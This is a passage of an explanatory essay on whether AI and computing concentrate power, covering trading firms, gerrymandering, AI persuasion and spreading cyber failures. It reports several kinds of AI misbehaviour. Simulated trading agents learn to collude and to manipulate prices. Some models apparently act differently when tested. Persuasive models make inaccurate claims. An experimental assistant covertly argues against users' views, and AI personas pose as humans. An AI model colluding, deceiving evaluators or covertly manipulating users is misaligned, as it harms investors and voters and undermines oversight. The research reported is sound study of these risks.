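A firm that trades faster than its rivals gets richer but cannot compel anyone, so the clearest link to political power is donations. Ken Griffin, who founded the trading firm Citadel Securities, and Jeff Yass, a co-founder of its competitor Susquehanna, each gave about $100 million to influence the 2024 American elections. Only part of their wealth came from fast trading. Griffin also runs a hedge fund, and Susquehanna invested early in the company that owns TikTok.

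It is harder to show that the money changed any decisions. In 2020 the SEC let IEX, a small exchange, offer a type of order that protects slower investors from faster ones. Citadel Securities, one of the richest trading firms, sued to block the change, which directly affected its business, and lost in 2022. Firms may have more success in private meetings.

### Why AI may favour the largest firms

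Thierry Foucault, a finance professor in Paris, expects AI to give large firms a further advantage. In the Atlanta Fed panel discussion *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), he argued that firms must spend heavily on computers and staff before AI earns them anything, so rivals may struggle to catch up with those that invest early.

Foucault also worries that the leading firms will use AI mostly to extract information from other people's trades. Those trades are informative only because somebody spent time studying companies, which pays less if a program can copy the results at once. He and two colleagues found that American analysts had become better at forecasting company earnings in the short term but worse at forecasting several years ahead. They connect this to the growth of new data sources, which mostly help with short-term forecasts. If prices come to reflect less about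 the distant future, investors may put money into the wrong companies. The harm would build up slowly and would not look like a crash.

### Programs that collude without being told to

Older trading programs follow their owners' instructions, but newer ones can find their own strategies by trial and error. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes simulations by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which these newer programs learned to hold back from competing with each other.

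Traders who know that a share is underpriced can each make more money if they all buy less of it. Suppose two traders know that a share selling for $100 is worth $110. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and they pay the final price for all of them. If each maximises its own profit, each buys about 3,300 shares and makes about $11,100. If each buys only 2,500, each makes $12,500. The price then ends at $105 instead of nearly $107, so other investors learn less about what the share is worth.

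But either trader could cheat by buying 3,750 shares while the other bought 2,500, and make about $14,100, which is $1,600 more than by cooperating. If the other trader then stopped holding back, the cheat would make about $1,400 less in every later round than under cooperation, so two such rounds would more than cancel the gain. Human traders would normally have to discuss an agreement to hold back, and regulators usually look for evidence of communication or intent.

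The simulated programs used a method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table with a score for every action in every situation. After each trade it updates the score:

*new score* = (1 − *α*) × *old score* + *α* × (*profit* + *expected future profit*)

Here *α* is the weight the program gives to its latest experience. If *α* is 0.1, the old score is $100, and the trade loses $200 with no expected future profit, the new score is $70. The program usually picks the action with the highest score but sometimes tries another, and does so less often over time.

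Dou, Goldstein and Ji had these programs act as informed speculators in a simulated market. The other participants were a market maker, long-term investors who did not respond to new information, and "noise" traders, who bought and sold for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. The researchers compared the programs' profits with what they would have earned under full competition and as a perfect cartel.

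The programs colluded when there was little noise and when there was a lot, but not in between. With little noise, a program could detect from the price when a competitor was trading too aggressively, and it learned to punish this by trading aggressively itself. With a lot of noise, the programs colluded by mistake, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". When an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, its score fell and the program stopped trying it, so the score might never be corrected. Good luck had no such lasting effect, because the program kept making any trade whose score was too high and soon corrected the error.

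In a second study, the researchers gave the programs some ability to plan ahead. These programs learned to push the price up further than good news justified, then sell to traders who buy whatever is rising. This is more worrying for stability than simple collusion because it makes prices swing more widely, while collusion mainly makes trading more expensive. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England committee that monitors financial risks, had raised a related danger in the speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). He said neural networks "could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock" (Reuters, 2024).

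Goldstein thinks the results should carry over to real markets because the programs, unlike human volunteers, can't tell a laboratory from the real world. This is true of a simple table of scores but may not be true of more advanced models, some of which behave differently when being tested (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). The simulated market may also be unrealistic. In a real one, new competitors can arrive, firms replace their software, and conditions may change before programs have had enough practice to settle into collusion.

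Nobody has yet shown that programs collude in share trading, and researchers can't check this in market data because they don't know which traders use which algorithms. The best evidence from outside a laboratory comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that, where two stations competed, profit margins rose after both had apparently adopted pricing software but not after only one had. This suggests that programs can collude in a real market, though a pair of petrol stations is much simpler than a stock exchange.

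### A hundred similar traders

AI agents could also cause trouble without colluding, by making the same decision at the same time. Suppose 100 traders each buy or sell one unit, with equal chances of either. If they decide independently, most of their orders cancel out, and the rest of the market typically has to absorb a difference of about 10 units (the standard deviation, which is the square root of 100), compared with 100 units if they all make the same decision.

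If any two traders' choices have a correlation of *ρ*, the typical net order from *n* traders is:

√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With 100 traders and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 71 units. This correlation means any two traders choose the same side 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose independently.

| How often two traders choose the same side | Correlation | Net order, 100 traders | Net order, 10,000 traders |
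|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 33 | about 3,160 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 71 | about 7,070 |

Adding independent traders makes a market steadier because more of their buy and sell orders cancel out. With equal-sized orders, going from 100 traders to 10,000 cuts the typical net order from 10% of the total to 1%. Adding traders who behave alike hardly helps. If the correlation between their orders is even 0.1, the typical net order is still almost a third of the total, however many traders there are. A market with thousands of participants could therefore still be fragile if most of them used a few similar models.

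People can trade alike too, as the portfolio insurers did in 1987 and the quantitative funds did in 2007. The formula also doesn't show whether traders will buy or sell, so similar agents could slow a fall as well as deepen it. Partly for reasons like this, experts disagree about the overall effect. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025), Fed governor Lisa Cook said generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease financial stability.

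The investor Paul Kedrosky, who spoke on the same panel as Foucault, described two early experiments. In one, language models were given thinly disguised versions of seven financial upheavals, from the Great Depression to recent years. They tended to underreact to real crises and overreact to trivial events. In the other, once adaptive AI traders made up only about 6% of a simulated market, it began to move in step and had one crisis after another. Kedrosky called this work "purely experimental", and the threshold presumably depends on how closely the simulated traders watch and copy each other, so 6% should not be treated as a limit for real markets.

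### What regulators have seen so far

The Bank of England has become more concerned about trading agents over the past year, although it has not reported a crisis caused by one. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The committee later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach, which the Bank denied (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In its reply, the Bank said the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly".

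In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. She warned that this could change quickly, and that agents that respond in the same way could make prices swing more in a crisis. The Bank is running simulations with other central banks to learn which design features lead agents to herd. Breeden considered AI-assisted cyber attacks the most immediate danger.

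In another speech, *Principals and Agents*, on 11 November, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). These forecasts rest largely on simulations and on reasoning from past crashes.

Few firms in a survey by the Bank and another British regulator gave their agents broad autonomy. Of the firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These categories overlap. Because the figures cover all kinds of financial work, the share of firms that let an agent trade freely may be below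 2%.

AI agents could also speed up a bank run. If millions of customers let software move their savings to the safest or best-paying account, the software might empty a weak bank before anyone could arrange a rescue. People can already withdraw money quickly by phone. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, has put more emphasis on other dangers. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned about cyber attacks, the high prices of AI companies' shares and investors' growing debts. Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England, so the two institutions' warnings are not fully independent. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026)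 reports that in October the board published final guidance on adopting AI responsibly.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both alone and in groups. But the similar traders it describes moving a market this autumn were hedge funds. Many had borrowed heavily to make similar trades in government bonds, and when they cut back, they apparently helped push up the French government's borrowing costs. Damage to other markets was limited.

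## Can computing decide who wins elections?

Computers can change the result of a close election even if they change few votes, because a candidate with a small advantage can win the whole office. A trading firm with a small advantage makes only a small profit on each trade. If a party draws the districts, computers can also help it win more seats without changing any votes.

### Three districts out of five

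Suppose a state has 500 voters in five districts of 100, and one party has 200 supporters, or 40%. If every district has the same mix of voters, the party loses all five by 60 votes to 40. But if the mapmaker puts 60 of its supporters in each of three districts and 10 in each of the other two, the party wins three of the five. It could not win four, because majorities in four districts would take at least 204 voters.

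Gerrymandering is the American term for drawing electoral districts to favor a party. It is named after Elbridge Gerry, a governor of Massachusetts who approved a contorted district in 1812. Computers have made it more precise. A mapmaking program starts with past results from each ward, a small area in which officials count votes. It moves one ward from one district to a neighboring one, adds up the votes again, and checks that the districts still have equal populations and are each in one piece. If the change helps the chosen party, the program keeps it. The program can test millions of changes this way. It sometimes keeps one that hurts the party, because accepting only improvements can leave it stuck on a mediocre map.

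Mapmakers often choose changes to district boundaries themselves, using software that immediately shows the effect on each party. The Republican aides who drew Wisconsin's state legislative maps in 2011 worked this way, and labelled some of their drafts "assertive" and "aggressive".

### Nineteen thousand other maps of Wisconsin

Much the same technique can expose a gerrymander. A researcher has the program score maps only on politically neutral requirements, such as compact districts and whole counties. In a common version, the program always accepts a change that improves the score, and accepts one that worsens it by *d* with probability *e*^(−*d*). It accepts a change that worsens the score by 1 about 37% of the time, and one that worsens it by 5 less than 1% of the time. After many steps, the program has produced a wide range of reasonable maps.

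The researcher then adds up real votes under each simulated map. *Quantifying Gerrymandering in Ohio* (2026), which compares Ohio's last three congressional maps with simulated ones, explains that if an official map resembles the simulated maps on neutral requirements but produces extreme partisan results, geography and the law can't account for those results.

In 2012 Republicans won 60 of the 99 seats in the Wisconsin State Assembly with slightly less than half of the vote. *Evaluating Partisan Gerrymandering in Wisconsin* (Herschlag, Ravier and Mattingly, 2017) compared the official map with 19,184 simulated ones and found that it was more favourable to Republicans than over 99% of them. The effect was largest when Republicans did badly. Under the official map, the party kept about 60 seats as its hypothetical vote share fell from 51% to 48%. In 2014 and 2016, when Republicans got more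 votes, the map gave them a fairly normal number of seats.

Part of this advantage came from where voters live. Many Wisconsin Democrats live in Milwaukee and Madison, where their candidates win by far more votes than they need. With the voting pattern of 2012, Republicans needed only about 47–49% of the vote to win a 50-seat majority under most of the simulated maps. But when Herschlag and colleagues adjusted the vote so that each party won a majority in half of the simulated maps, Republicans still won 56 seats under the official map.

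These figures are estimates. Many candidates had no opponent, so the researchers used other elections to fill in the votes for 27% of wards in 2012 and almost half in 2016. They also assumed that people would have voted the same way under a different map. Still, the official map is so extreme that modest errors would not make it look ordinary, and a larger set of 84,500 simulated maps gave the same results.

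Simulations are less decisive in court, because opposing experts can choose different requirements for the simulated maps. *Untangling the Dueling Expert Witnesses* (2022) notes that experts' simulations often ignored how many counties a map split, so the simulated maps did not resemble legal ones. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal courts cannot hear complaints that a map is unfair to a party, although some state courts still do.

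Wisconsin's Assembly map is one of the clearest examples of a party using computers to entrench itself. In 2018 the state elected a Democratic governor, but Republicans won 63 of the 99 Assembly seats. Voters could remove individual politicians but had little chance of ending the Republican majority.

### The redrawing of 2025 and 2026

States normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In 2025 President Trump urged Republican states to do it again before the 2026 midterm elections, and California's Democrats responded with a new map. By June 2026 Republicans hoped to gain up to 16 seats from new maps in eight states, and Democrats up to six from California and Utah, according to PBS's *Republicans won the redistricting battle*. About two in five Americans lived in a state with new districts.

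Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) estimated that, to win the House of Representatives, Democrats needed to improve on Kamala Harris's margins in the 2024 presidential election by 3.1 percentage points under the old maps and 4.9 under the new ones. The new maps would therefore have changed who controlled the House only if the Democrats' improvement had fallen between those two figures.

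Democrats did much better than that, winning at least 257 of the 435 seats. Forecasters had rated nine of the districts that Republicans redrew as toss-ups or as leaning or likely Democratic, and Republicans lost all nine (Cameron, 2026, *Why Republican redistricting flopped*). Some Democrats argued that the new maps had backfired.

A gerrymander can backfire if a party spreads its supporters too thinly. Suppose the party in the earlier example has 220 supporters among the 500 voters.

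| Map | Supporters in each district | Seats won | Seats won after losing 5 voters per district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60, 60, 60, 20, 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Greedy | 53, 53, 53, 53, 8 | 4 | 0 |

Software can find the greedy map easily, but it cannot tell the party how people will vote in two years' time.

Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, estimated that Republicans won several more House seats under the new maps than they would have under the 2024 maps. The redrawing helped them in Texas and Florida, though it may have hurt them in North Carolina. It did not change which party controlled the House.

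A party gets this advantage by controlling a state's legislature, except where an independent commission draws the map. Greater computing power isn't the source, since both parties have good software and anyone can draw districts on the free website Dave's Redistricting. But computers make control of the legislature more valuable, which fits Kraemer and Dutton's finding that computers usually benefit whoever is already in charge.

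### From Simulmatics to Cambridge Analytica

It is harder to change people's votes than to move them into another district. In 1960 the company Simulmatics tried to help John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign with a computer. According to Janda's *Innovations in Information Technology in American Party Politics Since 1960*, the company used old polls of more than 100,000 people to sort voters into 480 types and recorded each type's views on 52 topics. Kennedy's Catholicism put off some Protestant voters, and the company advised him to speak frankly about it. Ordinary pollsters were giving him the same advice, so the computer may have made no difference.

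Statisticians on Barack Obama's 2008 and 2012 campaigns used data on individuals to score how likely each person was to vote and to support Obama. In 2012 they also scored how likely people were to change their minds. Volunteers used the scores to decide whom to visit. The campaign also tested several versions of its fundraising emails on small groups before sending the best one to everybody. These methods probably saved a lot of time and raised a lot of money, but Obama won in 2012 by almost five million votes, and the software is unlikely to have accounted for most of them.

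Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, made the much bolder claim that it could target voters according to their personalities. Its data came partly from a Facebook quiz app that about 300,000 people installed. The app also collected information about their friends, so it may have gathered data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never heard of it.

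The UK's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, seized the firm's computers and reported on them in 2020. She found the firm had mostly used well-known methods and widely available technology. Its predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data it had used to build its models, and some of its staff doubted what it was telling customers. She also found it had not taken part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries. The firm's use of the data was a serious breach of privacy, but there is no good evidence that the firm decided an election.

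### How much do real campaigns persuade?

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted a randomly chosen group of voters and left others alone. Their best estimate, published in 2018, was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on which candidate people chose in a general election. Contact early in a campaign sometimes changed people's minds, but the effect usually faded before they voted. Campaigns were more persuasive in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't choose their usual party.

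An average effect of zero across many campaigns does not rule out small effects. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) estimate that political advertising realistically has an effect of less than one percentage point. An effect of that size could decide a very close race, but the other side usually advertises too.

Reminding supporters to vote may be easier than persuading opponents. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook ran an experiment on 61 million American users. Most saw a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. Robert Bond and colleagues checked the public voting records of about six million users and found that this reminder raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points, while a reminder without the pictures had no effect. They estimated that the experiment produced 340,000 extra votes, mostly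 because people influenced their close friends.

Facebook did not favour either party, but a company with that reach could show the reminder only to one side's supporters. If it raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points, showing it to a million of them would produce about 4,000 votes. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Few campaigns could do this themselves, because the experiment relied on knowing who everybody's friends were.

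Microtargeting, which means using data about individuals or small groups to choose messages for them, has had mixed results. In 2023 Ben Tappin and colleagues compared it with showing everybody the single message that had tested best. Microtargeting was at least 70% more persuasive for an immigration bill, but had no clear advantage for universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). Using several facts about each person worked no better than using one, so a campaign may get most of the benefit from knowing a voter's party, without buying a detailed profile.

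### Nine minutes with a chatbot

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can answer objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in the UK for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes and rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues.

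Conversations moved people by about 9 points on average. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Personalising the arguments added only 0.43 points on average, which fits the earlier evidence on microtargeting.

Training a model with ten times as much computation made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. But two versions of GPT-4o, which were probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which replies would be persuasive, and used it to choose from at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, so a group without a large data centre could have a very persuasive chatbot.

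The most effective instruction was to use plenty of facts and evidence. It raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points but made the claims less accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under others. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would move people about 16 points, or 26 if they initially disagreed. In those conversations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, about twice the average.

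False claims did not seem to help in themselves. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more of them but did not become more persuasive. A model that produces as many claims as possible may make false ones because it runs out of true ones.

People's views of a famous candidate are probably harder to change. In a study published in *Nature* the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that supported either Harris or Trump before the 2024 election. Vargiu and Nai report that the chats moved people by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of this remained a month later. The effect was over ten points for a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs and around ten points among opposing voters in Canada and Poland.

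Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 on such a scale will still probably vote for Trump, so a move of 3 points does not mean that 3% of people changed their vote. The participants also knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

In all three countries, models that supported right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told them all to be truthful. If campaigns used such models widely, some voters would get worse information than others.

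### Faster than a champion debater

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare, but the AI was still 4.6 points more persuasive. It was also more persuasive than professional canvassers, and in a separate test it raised more than three times as much money as they did for Save the Children.

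The AI's main advantage was speed. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. So the AI won by making more arguments, not necessarily better ones. People could also barely tell which of its claims were false.

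Among people whom the researchers questioned again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to about zero. A campaign would therefore want to reach voters shortly before the election, when other campaigns are also trying to reach them.

### Few voters want to talk politics with a machine

Participants in these experiments were paid for their attention, but a campaign has to find voters who will choose to talk to its chatbot for nine minutes.

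In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) bought advertisements from Meta, Facebook's parent company, that invited people to chat with an AI about politics. One set of advertisements cost about $200 and produced 55 conversations. Even when they offered $1 per conversation, fewer than 1% of the people who saw the advertisement sent the chatbot two or more messages.

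They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48–74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertisements. But this comparison favours the chatbot, because it assumes that a conversation works as well in real life as in a paid survey, while an advertisement keeps only 1% of its survey effect. The experts they consulted typically expected an advertisement to keep about 14%. At that rate, an advertisement would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot.

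An AI company might not have to look for people to persuade, because millions already use its chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 registered voters used an AI assistant for everyday tasks. In one group, after four weeks, the assistant began to argue against the user's views on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

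| | Change in opinion (standard deviations) | Change in a hypothetical vote |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. Four in ten people in the hidden persuasion group never saw a mention of basic income, even after the researchers encouraged everyone to discuss the economy. People who were likely to see more mentions were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a whole conversation. Some of the difference between hidden and open persuasion is due to timing, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended.

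Users were also more likely to think the assistant was biased and less willing to recommend it. A company whose assistant argued harder would probably persuade more people, but would also be easier to catch. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about baseball, and news outlets quickly reported it.

The experiment tested one issue and a restrained set of instructions, and the participants knew they were in a study. A company might achieve more by changing how it trains its model or by acting over years instead of weeks. People may also start asking chatbots about politics more often. In late September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues.

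### Invented people

A campaign could use chatbots that pose as people to reach voters who won't choose to talk to a chatbot. In January 2026, Daniel Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned in *Science* about "swarms" of AI personas. One operator could run thousands of these, each with its own personality and a memory of past conversations. They could join online communities, find out which arguments work there and share them with each other. They would be harder to detect than older automated accounts, because those often posted the same text.

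Swarms might also make an unpopular opinion look popular. This could matter even if the swarms' arguments were weak, because people are more willing to express a view when they think others share it. Kuran's theory of revolutions depends on the same tendency.

Simpler versions already exist. In July 2024 the US Justice Department said it had found 968 accounts on X that a Russian operation had created with AI software, many of them posing as Americans. A Russian-linked news site called DCWeekly published more articles after it began using AI to write them, and readers found them about as persuasive as before. But OpenAI described five covert operations that had used its models by May 2024 and said that none had gained a significantly larger audience as a result.

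Better personas may be harder to spot. In 2025, moderators of a debating forum on Reddit revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments on the forum for months. Some of the personas claimed to be trauma counsellors or victims of abuse. The forum's users had not generally realised they were arguing with software.

Nobody has shown that AI personas changed the result of an election. That is weak reassurance, because the most successful operations may be the ones that have not been discovered. But these personas compete for attention with everything else online, and a thousand accounts that mostly talk to each other will persuade nobody.

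### The first expensive AI election

Campaigns have been quicker to use AI for advertisements. Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 that campaigns had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the American midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. That is probably less than 2% of all spending on political advertising during the two-year election cycle. The money also paid for showing the ads, not for making them, so much of it would probably have gone on ordinary ads without AI.

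Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, while others made fake videos of their opponents. One fake video showed a candidate for the Senate in Texas delivering a monologue that never happened. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% had no disclosure of this, according to *Fortune*.

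About 90% of the ads in Nieman Lab's report came from groups on the Republican side, which then lost heavily. Republicans might have done even worse without the ads, but it is hard to see how the ads could have decided the election.

### Trust in the result

An attempt to influence an election can be destabilising even if it changes few votes. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election. According to intelligence documents, about 25,000 TikTok accounts took part in a coordinated campaign for him that resembled Russian operations elsewhere. In December the constitutional court cancelled the election two days before the final round. Romania held a new election the following May without Georgescu, and many of his supporters believed the court had stolen his victory.

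It remains unclear how many votes the TikTok campaign won him, and Romanian journalists later reported that another party had paid for part of it. If the accounts changed few votes, the court disrupted the election more than they did, but if they changed many, letting the result stand might have been worse. The court had only days to decide, and the evidence could not show how much difference the accounts had made.

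Politicians can also damage trust without sophisticated technology. Trump's false claims about the 2020 election led to an attack on the Capitol, and they spread mainly because a president repeated them. AI may make it easier to fake evidence for such claims and to dismiss real evidence against them. In August 2024, Trump falsely said that Harris had used AI to fake a crowd, although thousands of people had seen it in person.

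Gerrymandering may cause a slower loss of trust, because people whose party wins the most votes but never a majority of seats have a real grievance. It can also set off a feedback loop, as when California redrew its districts in response to redistricting in Texas. The effect on trust may therefore be more serious than the effect on any single election, but it is much harder to measure.

### Who can afford to compete?

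When computers were expensive, they helped national parties more than individual candidates, according to Janda. As costs fell, candidates began to run their own systems and overtook the parties. The parties later regained some influence because good data on voters remained hard to collect. *Digitizing the Social Contract* (Howard, 2017) describes a similar change at a data company that first served wealthier campaigns and later sold to even the smallest grassroots groups.

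AI could help small campaigns further. A town council candidate who cannot afford a film crew can now use it to make a decent video, and volunteers can use it to help with leaflets, translation and research. If a small model can be almost as persuasive as a large one, the richest campaign will not necessarily have the most persuasive chatbot.

But if every candidate can cheaply make a thousand videos, voters will not have time to watch them all, and the money to put one in front of them may matter even more. An established campaign also starts with a list of supporters and years of data about them, which a newcomer cannot easily get.

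Equal access would still leave some power with the suppliers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company could give every campaign the same model but decide which positions it will argue for. Facebook could similarly decide who saw its reminder to vote. Either choice could give one side an advantage, though in most elections it would probably be too small to change the winner.

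## Can trouble in one field spread to the others?

Armies, traders, governments and campaigns use many of the same networks, software suppliers and lenders, so a fault or attack that starts in one field could reach another. If this happens often, the total danger is greater than the sum of the dangers each field would pose on its own.

Whether trouble spreads between fields matters most in the worst years. Suppose that in any year there is a 5% chance of a major cyber attack and a 4% chance of a financial crisis. If the two are unrelated, both will happen in the same year about once every 500 years. If an attack raises that year's chance of a crisis to 20%, both will happen in the same year about once a century. The overall chance of a crisis rises only from 4% to 4.8%, but a government becomes five times as likely to face both in the same year.

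### A false report reaches the stock market

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account to report falsely that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow fell 143 points, or just under 1%. KQED reported an estimate that shares in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, lost $136.5 billion. WatersTechnology's *Post ‘Hash Crash,’ Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues* puts the loss at $121 billion and adds that oil prices and bond yields also dropped. The agency and the White House quickly denied the story, and prices had roughly recovered about six minutes after the post.

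The US Department of Justice later charged members of the Syrian Electronic Army over the post. The group said it hacked in support of President Bashar al-Assad. Supporters of one side in Syria's civil war had briefly moved the American stock market by breaking into a single account.

Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* blames the fall in stocks on trading programs that read the news and sell without human approval. The programs probably did much of the selling, but human traders also read Twitter and can sell within seconds. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* argues that it is hard to establish what the programs did, because the crash was over so fast and their owners keep them secret.

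The market recovered quickly, partly because reporters already in the White House could easily check the story. Falling share prices also could not make the story true. A false report that a bank is running out of money is more dangerous, because customers who believe it may withdraw their savings and cause the bank to fail.

A false report can cause a similar swing without any hacking. In April 2025 American shares jumped when a false report spread on X that President Trump was considering a pause in his new tariffs, then fell when the White House denied it. Two days later he announced a pause. Fortune (2026) describes a market that one post can move by 6%.

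### A cyber attack escapes from Ukraine

In June 2017 Russian military intelligence attacked Ukraine with malicious software now called NotPetya. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) explains how it spread. The attackers first broke into M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms used to file their taxes, and hid a way into its users' computers. NotPetya then moved between machines using Eternalblue, a tool that the NSA had developed and hackers had leaked two months earlier. Microsoft had already released a fix for the weakness that Eternalblue exploited, but NotPetya could enter one computer without the fix, steal an administrator's password from its memory and use it to enter computers that had the fix.

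The NotPetya malware encrypted files and demanded a ransom, but its makers had not kept track of the codes needed to recover them. Their real aim was to paralyse Ukraine. The malware soon spread through multinational companies with offices there and disabled their computers all over the world. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and dock workers in New York and New Jersey went back to paper. The drug company Merck could not supply some vaccines.

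Crosignani and colleagues studied eight large companies that reported total losses of about $1.8 billion. They used records of almost a million business relationships to find these companies' customers, and estimated that the customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits, four times as much. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most.

The damage mostly stopped with these customers. The researchers found no significant effect on the customers' own customers or on the eight companies' suppliers. Many affected customers drew on credit that banks had already promised them, which let them keep investing and employing people. Maersk's volume fell by only 20%, because its staff did the rest of the work by hand. The advertising company WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because it had never fully connected its systems. This is good evidence for Perrow's argument that separate modules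 limit the spread of a failure.

Two state agencies lost control of their tools. The NSA's Eternalblue ended up in NotPetya, a Russian weapon that hit companies far from Ukraine. Eternalblue had also helped spread WannaCry, which disrupted thousands of appointments at English hospitals in May 2017. The United States and Britain blamed that attack on North Korea. The United States and its allies publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya, and Washington imposed sanctions, but nobody responded with force.

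The economist Gofman (2020), commenting on *Pirates without Borders*, asked whether attacks like the one in 2017 threaten the whole economy. He identified lost sales, lost credit and infected computers as separate ways for damage to spread between firms. In 2017 credit reduced the damage instead of spreading it, but it would not have done so if the attack had also disabled the banks.

### One bad update

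A supplier can cause similar disruption by accident. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. Its software runs in the core of Windows, where it can watch for attacks, but a mistake there can crash the whole machine. The update made the program look for a twenty-first piece of data when there were only twenty. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed.

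CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could not restart properly, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some American emergency phone lines stopped working. Parametrix, a company that insures against computer failures, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion. The main stock exchanges in New York and London kept trading.

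In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. The fault reached these organisations within minutes, whether or not they did business with each other, because they all used the same software. Governments that rely on a few suppliers have the same weakness.

Attackers can also use software updates to reach many organizations at once. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian spies had hidden a backdoor in an update from the software company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers, including American government departments, had installed the update. The spies used the backdoor to steal information from a small fraction of these customers, but they might have been able to wipe many of the customers' machines instead.

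Avoiding large suppliers may not make customers safer. A small supplier may be worse at keeping attackers out, and security software that updates slowly leaves its users exposed to new attacks. But sharing a supplier replaces many small, unrelated failures with a rarer one that hits every customer. TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability* reports that Andrew Bailey warned the finance ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, that cyber disruption can spread between countries through common technology providers. He urged financial institutions to prepare for severe cases.

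### When the computers are the asset at risk

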